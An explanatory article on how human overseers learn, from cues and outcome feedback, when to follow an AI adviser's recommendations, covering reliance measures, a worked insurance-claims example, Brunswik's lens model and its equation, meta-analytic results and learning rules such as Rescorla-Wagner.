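# How people learn from cues and feedback when to trust an AI adviser

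## Overall accuracy and reliability case by case

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an answer, which a person may follow or reject. For example, a dermatologist sees a suggested diagnosis beside a photograph of a mole, a court officer sees a predicted risk of rearrest, or a traveller asks an airline's chatbot about a refund. The overseer is the person who decides, case by case, whether to follow the advice. Having an overseer makes most sense if she can catch at least some of the adviser's mistakes. Most advisers are right more often on some cases than on others, and the overseer usually has to find out for herself which cases those are.

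Psychologists have studied this sort of learning for about seventy years, mostly without AI. In their experiments, people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues. A cue is any feature of a case, or of a piece of advice, that a person can observe and use to predict something. Participants often get outcome feedback, meaning they learn the correct answer after each case. People in experiments with AI advisers face a closely related problem, but they have to predict whether the advice is right.

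Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, while reliance is the act of following its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust ratings correlated with following the advice at r = .425, which leaves over four fifths of the variation in following unexplained. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated one assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

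Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person takes the adviser's answer, given that it differs from the one she would have given alone. They also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, on which a person should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, because she cannot see whether the advice is correct when she decides. She can only form a belief about how likely it is to be correct, and act well or badly on that belief.

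A person's belief about how often an AI adviser is right may concern its overall accuracy, which is the share of all cases it gets right, or its conditional reliability, which is the share it gets right among cases of a given kind. A person can use overall accuracy to decide whether always following the advice is better than never following it. But because overall accuracy is the same number for every case, it gives no reason to follow the advice on one claim and reject it on the next.

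### An invented insurance adviser

This example and its figures are invented. An AI adviser screens insurance claims and recommends paying or refusing each one. Half of its recommendations carry a large "high confidence" label and half a "low confidence" label. A fifth of the claims under each label are handwritten, which only a small tag on the overseer's screen indicates. The adviser performs poorly on handwritten claims.

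| Adviser's accuracy | High confidence | Low confidence | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed claims (80%) | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Handwritten claims (20%) | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| All claims | 88% | 78% | 83% |

The overseer working alone is right 75% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she does equally well on every kind of claim.

If she always follows the advice, she gets 83% of claims right. Using the confidence label can't improve on this. The adviser is ten points more accurate under "high" than under "low", but even under "low" it is right 78% of the time, compared with her 75%. Her best policy is therefore to follow the advice at both levels. If she rejects it whenever the label is "low", her accuracy drops to 81.5%. The handwriting tag can raise her accuracy, because on handwritten claims the adviser is right 55% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. If she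 rejects the advice on those claims only, she reaches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%.

Nobody could work out this policy from the overall accuracy of 83% alone. An adviser that was right on 83% of every kind of claim would have the same overall accuracy, and the best policy would be to always follow it.

### When it pays to be selective

The example generalises to any set of cases that the overseer can sort into recognisable kinds. For each kind, let *w* be its share of all cases, *r* the adviser's conditional reliability and *h* the overseer's own accuracy. She does best by following the adviser wherever *r* exceeds *h*. Her gain over always following the adviser is the sum of *w*(*h* − *r*) over the kinds where her own judgment is better, which in the insurance office is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.55), or four percentage points. If there are no such kinds, overriding the adviser can only lower her accuracy.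 An overseer who is more accurate than the adviser on average needs instead to recognise the cases where the adviser is better. If different kinds of case look alike on the screen, she can respond only to their average.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out what happens when a person who can't tell good advice from bad tries to be selective. (The paper dates from the late 1980s but went online in 2013.) In their example, the decision aid is right 70% of the time and its user, unaided, 60%. The user knows that the aid is fallible, so he thinks over each piece of advice and accepts half of it. This takes time, so his accuracy falls to 40% when he rejects the advice and solves the problem himself. Together they are right 55% of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55), which is worse than either would do alone.

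The drop to 40% explains much of this result, but not all of it. If no time were lost, the pair would reach 0.65, still below the aid's 0.70.

If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, the result rises to 0.66. Lehner and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it does beat the unaided user, but accepting all the advice would have given 0.70. By their equation, the user must accept about 78% of correct advice and reject about 78% of wrong advice to do better than accepting everything. Without the time penalty, about 61% of each would be enough. So when the adviser is more accurate than the user, a user with a modest ability to tell good advice from bad may still do better by accepting all of it.

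Two other cases in the paper are more encouraging. If the aid is right only 55% of the time but the user accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice, the pair reaches an accuracy of 0.68, higher than either achieves alone. A user who knows little about the aid can also partly make up for this by knowing when he himself is likely to fail. If he can predict his own success 70% of the time, and consults an aid that is right 70% of the time only when he expects to fail, accuracy reaches 0.74.

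People can sometimes judge an AI's advice without solving the problem themselves. A clerk, for example, can know that handwriting causes trouble for the system without having worked out whether a particular claim deserves payment. Lehner and colleagues doubt that a weaker problem solver can judge a stronger one's advice, and they assume by default that the weaker one will accept it indiscriminately. But they also cite an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked led to much better performance.

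The benefit of deciding case by case whether to trust an AI aid depends partly on whether the user and the aid make mistakes on different cases. Suppose the aid is right on 70% of problems and the user, working alone, on 60%. If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of problems, which is the highest accuracy the user could reach by choosing between the two answers. If the aid is right wherever the user would be, that maximum falls to 70%, and the user can do no better than always accepting the aid's answer.

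Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the condition in terms of disagreements. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person always keeps an answer that both parties share. They prove that if the adviser is more accurate on average, the pair outperforms both members if and only if the adviser is wrong in more than half of the cases in which the person overrules it. The insurance figures are consistent with this result if the overseer's errors are independent of the adviser's. When she disagrees with the advice, the adviser is wrong 71% of the time on handwritten claims and 46% of the time on low-confidence claims.

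People often fall short of this standard. Campagner and colleagues checked seven sets of clinical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three sets, doctors with AI advice were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. In one of these four, twelve radiologists judged knee scans with simulated AI advice. They kept their own answer against correct advice 238 times and against wrong advice 202 times. The radiologists were right on 76% of the scans alone and 77% with the advice, while the AI was right on 80%.

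Laypeople did worse in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on used-car prices. The AI was right on 75% of the listings. Participants who saw only its advice were right on 61.8%, so always agreeing with it would have raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points. Across all versions of the display, the 240 participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases.

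A low score of this kind can come from rejecting advice too often or in the wrong cases. In the insurance office, an overseer who rejects the advice on a random fifth of the claims gets 81.4%, while one who rejects it on the handwritten fifth gets 87%. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall from ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

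In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction using signal detection theory, the standard way to separate how well a person tells two things apart from how ready they are to answer "yes". They reanalysed ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These pooled rates give a *d*′, the usual measure of discrimination, of about 0.4, which is weak but above zero, the value for no discrimination. People were also generally reluctant to switch. The AI was right in roughly 21 of every 34 disagreements, so always switching would have produced 21 correct answers, compared with the 17 or 18 people actually produced.

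### Where an overseer can look for signs

To do better than relying on an adviser's overall accuracy, an overseer needs cues that vary from case to case. She can look for them in the adviser's output, in the case itself, or in whether the advice agrees with her own view. How well a cue predicts whether the advice is correct and how heavily people rely on it are separate quantities, each with its own measure.

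Stated confidence is the obvious cue in an adviser's output. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students saw each recommendation marked "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time), and they knew these percentages. These students agreed less with the "somewhat" confident advice, slowed down and reported more work, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of students who saw no labels. When confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

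An earlier study of pilots and wing icing, by McGuirl and Sarter in 2006, found that confidence information helped. The low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot needed little skill to gain by rejecting it. When advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting it helps only people whose own judgment is right more often than that. The two results therefore need not conflict, though the tasks and participants also differed in other ways. The same condition, that people must be more accurate than the advice they reject, may also help explain why *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no statistically clear gain from showing the AI's predicted probabilities over showing its answer alone. People without help solved only 24.6% of those problems, so there were few on which they could do better than the AI.

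Wording and presentation are also output cues, and people use them whether or not they carry information. Participants in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, relied on surface signals such as quotations, although the coherence of the AI's reasoning also predicted whether it was right. Mishra and colleagues deliberately tested an uninformative cue by showing some participants the AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications, along with its combined verdict. They chose the listings so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched. Seeing the assessments match still made people more willing to follow the verdict, whether it was correct or incorrect, while seeing them conflict had no effect on their willingness.

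Cues in the case include its topic, source and difficulty. The handwriting tag is one such cue, and Lehner and colleagues suggest another, a warning from the aid when much of the data on a case is missing. An advantage of these cues is that an overseer can often read them before she looks at the advice.

When people get no feedback on outcomes, an adviser's agreement with their own view becomes important. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that if two judges are independent and both better than chance, their rate of agreement indicates to each how accurate the other is. The insurance overseer would agree with the adviser on 70% of typed claims and 52.5% of handwritten ones, so in principle she could discover the handwriting problem without ever learning how a claim turned out. Agreement is less helpful on a single claim. When they agree,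 the adviser is right 94% of the time, but she has nothing to decide. When they disagree, it is still right 62% of the time. If the two make the same mistakes, agreement is no longer a sign of accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the share of cases in which the team failed to take up correct advice rose to 64.5%.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) use a similar division in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They examine how users respond to hallucinations from an assistant that a company, hospital or public body offers in its own name. Hallucinations here are plausible answers that the facts or the source do not support. The paper reviews existing studies and reports no new experiment. It distinguishes output-based skepticism, which is triggered by features of the response such as an inconsistency or a clash with what the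 user already knows, from category-based skepticism, which comes from knowing that certain content, such as numbers, policy terms or citations, is more error-prone or matters more if wrong. It also treats being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it as separate responses.

Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, 14 manipulated an output-based cue, three manipulated a category-based cue and one manipulated neither. All 18 examined reliance, six examined checking and only two examined skepticism, so when a warning changes what people do, it is often unclear which of these steps it affected. Few of the studies involved an organization's own adviser, and most of the evidence comes from related settings such as AI-assisted search, quizzes and simulated advice.

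General warnings had the weakest effect. Telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. This is roughly what the insurance example suggests, since such a warning describes overall accuracy and is the same for every case. Users relied less on wrong answers when they saw source citations or visible inconsistencies, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The most promising result came from Cabrera and colleagues, who told users where an AI system tends to fail. Across three domains, users then detected more errors and relied on the system more appropriately.

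That is weak evidence for conclusions about category cues. One of the other two studies in that group measured how far GPT-4 shifted people's opinions in debates, and introduced no AI errors. No study in the review compared a riskier category of content with a safer one in the same design. A medical study typically uses only medical questions, so if its participants check the answers carefully, it can't show whether the topic is the reason.

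## Cue validity, cue use and the lens model

An overseer may miss an adviser's mistakes because the cues carry little information, or because she makes poor use of cues that carry a lot. To tell these problems apart, we need two measurements for each cue. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is related to what she wants to predict. Cue use is how strongly her judgments are related to the cue.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik put cue validity and cue use into one diagram, the lens model. The cues stand in a column in the middle. The outcome, which the person can't observe directly, is on the left, and a line from it to each cue represents that cue's validity. Her judgment is on the right, and a line to it from each cue represents how much she uses that cue. She sees the outcome only through the cues, as one sees an object through a lens. Her judgments will tend to be accurate if she relies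 most on the most valid cues.

*Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) describes a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers. He can count floors, compare a tower with its neighbours, or think of the building he lives in. After each guess, his guide tells him the true height. *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement* (Rolison, 2009) gives the example of a physician making a diagnosis. Even an expert can't make an accurate diagnosis if the symptoms don't indicate the illness. When they do, accuracy depends on how the physician uses them.

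### What happens in an experiment

In the 1950s psychologists began to create laboratory tasks based on the lens model, a method called multiple-cue probability learning (MCPL). The cues can be categories, such as red and green, or quantities, such as the lengths of bars (Little & Lewandowsky, 2012).

A 1965 experiment by Todd and Hammond shows what a trial looks like. Seventy-two undergraduates saw cards, each showing a circle with a chord drawn across it and a pointer on its edge. The size of the circle and the positions of the chord and pointer varied. The students used these three cues to estimate a number on the back of each card. Those who received outcome feedback learned the number after each estimate, and had to work out from the series of cards how much each cue mattered.

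The experimenter sets the cue validities in advance and usually adds noise, so even someone who has learned them perfectly will sometimes be wrong. In the two experiments that Scholten and colleagues reanalysed, each of 246 trials showed one, two or three faces from a set of four. Participants guessed whether a witness was telling the truth or, in a gambling version, whether they would win, and then learned whether they were right. The four faces went with the positive outcome 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. One combination of three faces appeared 23 times and was followed by the positive outcome 21 times, while some other combinations were evenly split. Someone who always chose the likelier outcome would have been right on 204 of the 246 trials, or 83%.

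The early results were mixed. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises the first experiment with several cues at once, which Jan Smedslund published in 1955. Smedslund's students learned, but slowly and inefficiently, and they differed greatly from one another. In 1962 Summers gave ninth-graders three visual cues and found that they used each in proportion to its validity. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) reached a fairly favourable conclusion after 57 people worked through 200 trials with three cues. The participants' predictions correlated about 0.73 with the outcome, compared with 0.83 for the best linear rule. They weighted the cues a little too evenly, at about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, where the best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

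People can also relearn which cues matter. In another experiment from the same year, 29 nurses put three cues in the right order of importance within 20 trials. After 100 trials the experimenters swapped the strongest cue with the worthless one. The nurses adjusted their weights, but these didn't show the new order until the third block of 20 trials. An overseer faces a similar task when an adviser is updated, usually without knowing that anything has changed.

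### The lens model equation

In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues turned Brunswik's diagram into statistics. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch worked out how the statistical properties of a task limit the accuracy anyone can reach in it, and Tucker gave the resulting equation the form that researchers still use. It requires two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the person's judgments. Then

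rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues.
- Rₛ is the consistency of the judge, the correlation between her judgments and the linear rule that fits them best.
- G is knowledge, also called matching. It is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, and it equals 1 if she weights the cues in the same proportions as the environment does.
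- C is the leftover correlation, between the errors of the two regressions.

Regression splits each outcome and each judgment into a part that the cues predict and an error. The errors don't correlate with the cues, so they don't correlate with either predicted part. The outcomes and judgments can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts, which gives the first term of the equation, or through their errors, which gives the second. The equation is an identity that holds for any set of outcomes and judgments, so a good fit is no evidence that a person adds up weighted cues in her head.

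Suppose Rₑ is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0. A judge with a consistency of 0.7 has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. If her consistency rises to 0.9, her achievement rises to 0.65, although she knows no more about the cues. So a person can know nearly the right weights and still judge badly because she applies them inconsistently from case to case.

The equation also helps to explain the small shortfall in Peterson's experiment with 57 people. Their predictions correlated about 0.85 with those of the best linear rule, which equals G times Rₛ. Their consistency (Rₛ) was about 0.90, so G must have been about 0.94. On these figures, they lost somewhat more accuracy through inconsistency than through wrong weights.

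### Predicting whether the advice is right

To apply the lens model to an AI adviser, we can take whether the advice is correct as the outcome, coded 1 if it is and 0 if it is wrong. The overseer's judgment is then either how likely she thinks the advice is to be correct or whether she follows it.

In the insurance example, the two confidence labels differ by 10 points in accuracy, and typed and handwritten claims differ by 35. When both cue and outcome have only two values, the correlation between them is

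(difference in accuracy) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *q* is the share of cases with the cue and *p* is the adviser's overall accuracy. The confidence label has a validity of 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.376, or about 0.13. The handwriting tag has a validity of 0.35 × 0.4 / 0.376, or about 0.37. The tag would score higher still if handwritten claims were more common.

With the right weights, the two cues together give an Rₑ of only about 0.40, which is the most an overseer in this office can achieve with a linear rule. The table shows how close different overseers would come to that limit with C at 0.

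| What the overseer goes by | G | Achievement if fully consistent | Achievement if Rₛ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label only | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Both cues, weighted equally | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Handwriting tag only | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Both cues, weighted correctly | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

An overseer who notices only the tag loses very little. Even if she applies it carelessly, she does about twice as well as someone who follows the confidence label exactly.

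High achievement doesn't guarantee good decisions. The confidence label has a positive validity, yet the overseer gains nothing by acting on it. A correlation also doesn't reflect a person's general level of trust. Two overseers have the same rₐ even if one rates the advice on every claim 20 percentage points more likely to be correct than the other does. In Guo and colleagues' terms, achievement reflects discrimination but not whether the overseer follows the adviser too often overall. The mathematics also weights errors in both directions equally, which may be wrong for an insurer that loses more by paying a false claim than by refusing a good one.

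### Average results across five decades

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected the terms of the equation from 78 papers that appeared between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. Some tasks were artificial, while others had forecasters predict hail or physicians diagnose pneumonia. The journal version, published under the same title in 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reports much the same conclusions. The averages below come from the 2007 version.

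| Term | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, rₐ | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge, G | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Predictability, Rₑ | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Consistency, Rₛ | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Leftover correlation, C | 0.05 | 0.00 |

In most of these tasks, people learned to weight the cues roughly correctly. Their inconsistency reduced their accuracy about as much as the unpredictability of the outcome did. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated G·Rₑ, which is what a judge would achieve by applying her own rule consistently. Its mean was 0.64, compared with an actual achievement of 0.55. So a regression that copies a person's judgments, including her misconceptions, tends to predict better than she does. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a proper test would use new cases, but they had only the cases used to fit the regressions. Still, the result suggests that an overseer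 who already knows about the handwriting problem might gain more from a written rule than from reviewing another hundred claims.

G and Rₛ had almost no correlation with Rₑ across the tasks. People matched the weights about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. This is mildly encouraging for an overseer in the insurance office, where Rₑ is 0.40, although most of the tasks were far more predictable than that.

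Other features of the task mattered more. Mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. Experts had a lower average G than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but the difference disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the kind of task, and experts were then more consistent. In tasks with more than three cues, they also compared people who were given the cue values with people who had to find or assess the values themselves. The second group had higher achievement (0.62 against 0.46) and better knowledge, but lower consistency. A ready-made display of cues may therefore teach an overseer less, but the two groups came from different experiments, and the second group could also pick up information that the researchers hadn't measured.

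The evidence conflicts on whether having one dominant cue helps. In the meta-analysis, achievement averaged 0.66 when all cues deserved equal weight and 0.51 when each cue's weight exceeded the sum of all smaller ones. The insurance example is of the second, harder type. But in a 1963 experiment, Uhl gave 80 undergraduates tasks that differed only in how unequal the weights were, and they performed markedly better when the weights were very unequal. Uhl's comparison is cleaner because the tasks were otherwise identical, but only ten people did each task, and the cues predicted the outcome perfectly.

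In the many studies that tracked learning, achievement rose by an average of 0.18 from the first block of trials to the last, from a starting level of 0.41, over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's performance, measured as G·Rₛ, improved more when they received information about the true relations between cues and outcomes. They found no benefit from outcome feedback or from telling people how they themselves weighted the cues. This is limited evidence against outcome feedback, because only ten tasks in the comparison had no feedback. G·Rₛ improved by 0.28 in those tasks, compared with 0.17 in the 92 tasks with outcome feedback. It seems unlikely that withholding feedback helps people learn, so the tasks probably differed in other ways. The benefit of information about the true relations appeared in the regressions for G·Rₛ but not in those for achievement itself.

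These figures are averages over the participants in each task, typically about 19 people, and few papers reported individual results. An average G of 0.81 could mean that everyone was nearly right, or that most people were right and a few had learned nothing.

### The adviser as a second judge

An automated adviser also bases its judgments on cues, so it has its own lens, and the same equation can describe agreement between two judges. If the adviser's judgments replace the outcome, rₐ becomes the overseer's agreement with the adviser, and G measures how similarly the two weight the cues. This version leaves out the true outcome, so two judges who consistently rely on the same worthless cue will still agree perfectly.

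Ellen Bass and Amy Pritchett used this idea to build a method they call human-automated judge learning. In *Human-Automated Judge Learning* (2008), they tried it in three phases on a simplified air traffic task, in which people judged the risk of a conflict between aircraft and worked with an automated system that made the same judgment. The method's measures include the achievement of the person and of the automation, how much their judgments conflict, how much the person compromises with the automation or adapts to it over time, and how well the person can predict the automation's judgments. In *Human–Automated Judgment Learning* (2009), a chapter on the method, they also distinguish the actual similarity between the two judges from the similarity the person assumes.

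The experiment varied between participants whether they trained with noise in the sensor data and whether they had a display with information about the automation's judgment strategy. The display affected how much people conflicted and compromised with the automation. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those who judged the traffic better on their own were better at predicting its judgments. An earlier conference paper, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, describes this last result as a trend and adds that participants believed their judgments were closer to the automation's than they were.

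Better judges may have predicted the automation well because they understood its strategy, or because both they and the automation were often right. A person who expects the system to be right will predict an accurate system well but learn nothing about its failures. To catch mistakes, an overseer has to predict when the advice will be wrong, and predicting the advice itself is only part of that. The false sense of similarity could make this harder, since someone who thinks the adviser reasons as she does has less reason to look for cues it does not use.

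Seong and Bisantz applied the lens model to trust in decision aids. The chapter *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) sets out their framework, in which lens-model measures serve to describe the features of an automated aid that affect people's trust and to assess that trust. They propose giving the user this information in advance, so that she knows something about the aid's judgment policy and performance before she has to act on its estimates. (Their experiment *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance* gave users such information about aids of varying quality.)

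Two hypothetical aids show why this could matter. Both have an achievement of 0.56 in an environment where Rₑ is 0.8. Aid A weights every cue correctly but is inconsistent (G = 1, Rₛ = 0.7). Aid B is perfectly consistent but neglects an important cue (G = 0.7, Rₛ = 1). If A's errors are random, no cue predicts them, and even with long experience an overseer can learn only how often A fails. B's extra errors depend on the neglected cue, so an overseer who can see that cue can learn when to overrule B. Users who know only the aids' accuracy have no reason to treat them differently.

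Researchers have since extended the lens model to trust in AI more generally. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) presents a conceptual model, based partly on Brunswik's, in which people infer a system's actual trustworthiness from the cues available to them, so two people may judge the same system differently. The model concerns the system's trustworthiness, not whether its advice on a particular claim is correct.

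### Where linear weights mislead

The regressions assume that each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other cues are. The insurance example happens to fit this assumption, because a high-confidence label adds ten points on both typed and handwritten claims.

Suppose half of an office's claims are handwritten and half are typed, and half of each kind carry a high-confidence label. The adviser is always right on typed claims with high confidence and on handwritten claims with low confidence, and always wrong otherwise. Each cue alone has a validity of zero, as does any weighted sum of the two, so Rₑ is 0. An overseer who has worked out the rule still predicts every error. Her Rₛ is also 0, her C is 1, and all of her achievement comes from the second term of the equation. C, the "leftover correlation", can therefore reflect the most valuable thing a person has learned.

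Karelaia and Hogarth's low average for C is only weak evidence that this seldom happens, because many of the experimental papers gave no value for C and the meta-analysis set those missing values to 0. Karelaia and Hogarth defend this as reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data. C averaged 0.17 in the tasks with experts and 0.13 in those where people had to find or assess the cue values themselves. Those judges were probably using cues that the researchers had left out, or combining the listed cues in ways that a weighted sum can't represent.

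People can learn some nonlinear relations. In a 1965 experiment by Hammond and Summers, 30 people had to combine one cue that was linearly related to the outcome with another that was nonlinearly related to it. They improved at using both, and the instructions they received made a difference. A year later, Azuma and Cronbach concluded that their participants split the cases into groups and found a rule for each, rather than learning one overall rule. Correlations over all trials were therefore only a first approximation to what participants were doing. An overseer who thinks "it's fine on typed claims, but I check the handwritten ones" is reasoning in much the same way.

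Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues object to the idea that people weigh and add cues. They argue that people often use a rule such as take-the-best, in which they look at the most valid cue first and stop if it settles the matter. The best policy in the insurance office, rejecting the advice only on handwritten claims, is a rule of this kind. But a person must already know which cue is the most valid to use take-the-best, so the rule describes how she decides after learning and doesn't explain how she learned. Scholten and colleagues also cite experiments by Bröder, in which take-the-best users were more than half of the participants only under restrictive conditions, such as having to pay for each cue and seeing the cues one at a time. Under other conditions, most people appeared to weigh and add.

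When cues are correlated, a cue can also be valid without adding any information to the others. Suppose that the insurance adviser is right on 90% of typed claims and 55% of handwritten ones, regardless of the confidence label, and that 90% of handwritten claims get the low-confidence label. Half of all claims carry that label, as before. The advice will then be right on 77% of low-confidence claims and 89% of high-confidence ones, which gives the label a validity of 0.15. That is slightly higher than in the original example, even though the label now adds no information beyond the handwriting tag.

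Correlations can also misrepresent which cues the overseer uses. If she rejects all low-confidence advice and has never noticed the handwriting tag, her decisions will still correlate 0.40 with the tag. A researcher who looked only at that correlation would wrongly conclude that she uses it. A regression on both cues would show that she uses only the confidence label, because she follows it without exception. Real judgments are less consistent, and if the cues are also more closely related, a researcher may need a great many cases to separate their effects.

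Relying on the wrong one of two correlated cues does little harm as long as they stay correlated. If the insurer retrains the adviser so that handwritten claims no longer get low confidence, an overseer who relied on the confidence label can no longer use it to judge when to distrust the adviser on those claims, while one who relied on the handwriting tag is unaffected. It might have been impossible to tell from their past records which overseer was safer.

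Brunswik thought correlated cues were useful because a person can fall back on one when another is missing. He called this substitution vicarious functioning and considered it fundamental to behaviour. If another building hides the lower floors of a skyscraper, the tourist can estimate its height from what is typical in that district. An overseer might go by the handwriting tag when it appears and otherwise by a smudged scan.

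The data on whether related cues help people learn are hard to interpret. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks that gave people a chance to learn with tasks that didn't. When the cues were closely related, mean G·Rₛ was 0.83 with a chance to learn and 0.46 without. When the cues were unrelated, it was 0.73 and 0.72. They conclude that learning depends on related cues, but the averages come from different experiments with different people, and three of the four are based on only 12 or 13 tasks. Summers and other experimenters saw people improve from one block of trials to the next within a single task, which is better evidence of learning than a comparison between tasks.

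Substitution also makes Rₛ harder to interpret. The regression fits one set of weights to a person's judgments across the whole session. If she switches sensibly between cues, or changes her weights because she is learning, her judgments depart from that single rule and her consistency looks low. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the method can't capture the use of different cues on different trials. Some of the inconsistency in their averages may therefore reflect skill or learning, and we can't tell how much from the advantage of bootstrapping.

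### The diffusion lens model

Scholten and colleagues developed their diffusion lens model in reply to these problems. It describes a single decision and how decisions change over a session. On each trial, evidence for one answer or the other builds up with some noise until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. The average speed at which evidence builds up on trial *t*, called the drift rate, is

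*v*ₜ = *v*₀ + *b*ₜ × (validity of the cues shown)

where *v*₀ is a constant bias and *b*ₜ is the person's sensitivity to cue validity. If *v*₀ and *b*ₜ are both zero, she is guessing. As *b*ₜ rises, informative cues lead her to faster and more accurate answers. A separate part of the response time covers seeing the cues and pressing the key, and it grows by a fixed amount with each cue on the screen. The sensitivity, the threshold and the basic response time can all change from trial to trial, each by a small random step.

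The original analysis of the experiments with faces used only people's choices. Scholten and colleagues added response times, which help distinguish greater sensitivity to the cues from reduced caution. They found that sensitivity rose in every condition and that thresholds fell, which means people also became less cautious. Each additional face added about 150 milliseconds to the part of the response time that covers seeing and responding.

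In half of the conditions, trustworthy-looking faces signalled a lie or a loss. This slowed people down. In the first experiment, correct responses to a single face took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds when trustworthy-looking faces signalled the truth. Sensitivity was also generally lower when appearances were misleading, though in the gambling version the difference had nearly disappeared by the end of the session.

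The model handles change over time well, which the regressions average over. It also avoids fixed weights, because the validity in the formula belongs to the whole combination of faces on the screen. It handles substitution less well. A trial with fewer cues takes less time, but the model doesn't represent a person turning to one cue because another is missing. Because it uses the combination's validity, it also can't show which face a participant was relying on. To know whether an overseer had found the handwriting tag or was still relying on the confidence label, a researcher would need the older regressions, or a version of the model with a separate term for each cue.

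The model also fits poorly in one case, where two faces strongly predicted opposite outcomes and a third weakly predicted one of them. The strong faces cancelled out, so the weak one made its outcome more likely, by about 77% to 23%. People's judgments were less accurate than the model predicted. They seem to have had trouble using a weak cue while two strong ones disagreed. An overseer could have the same difficulty if the adviser's confidence and her own first impression point in opposite directions and only a small tag could decide between them.

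Scholten and colleagues call their treatment of change exploratory. The random steps let sensitivity go up or down, and the data show that it goes up. But the model has no rule for how the result of one trial changes the next judgment.

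## Learning from the outcome of each case

An overseer who finds out after each claim whether the adviser was right learns very little from any single claim. If the adviser gets a handwritten claim wrong, it may be bad at reading handwriting, or it may make the same sort of mistake on every kind of claim. The overseer has to combine many outcomes, and psychologists have two main accounts of how people do this. In the first, each outcome slightly raises or lowers an expectation. In the second, people form a hypothesis about what a cue means, then keep, change or drop it as outcomes come in.

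### The prediction-error rule

The best-known version of the first account is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a form of what is also called the delta rule. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. Ong, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?*, apply it to people in this simple form:

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*ₜ + α(*R*ₜ − *V*ₜ)

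Here *V*ₜ is what the person expects on trial *t* and *R*ₜ is what happens, for instance 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between them is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the person corrects after each trial.

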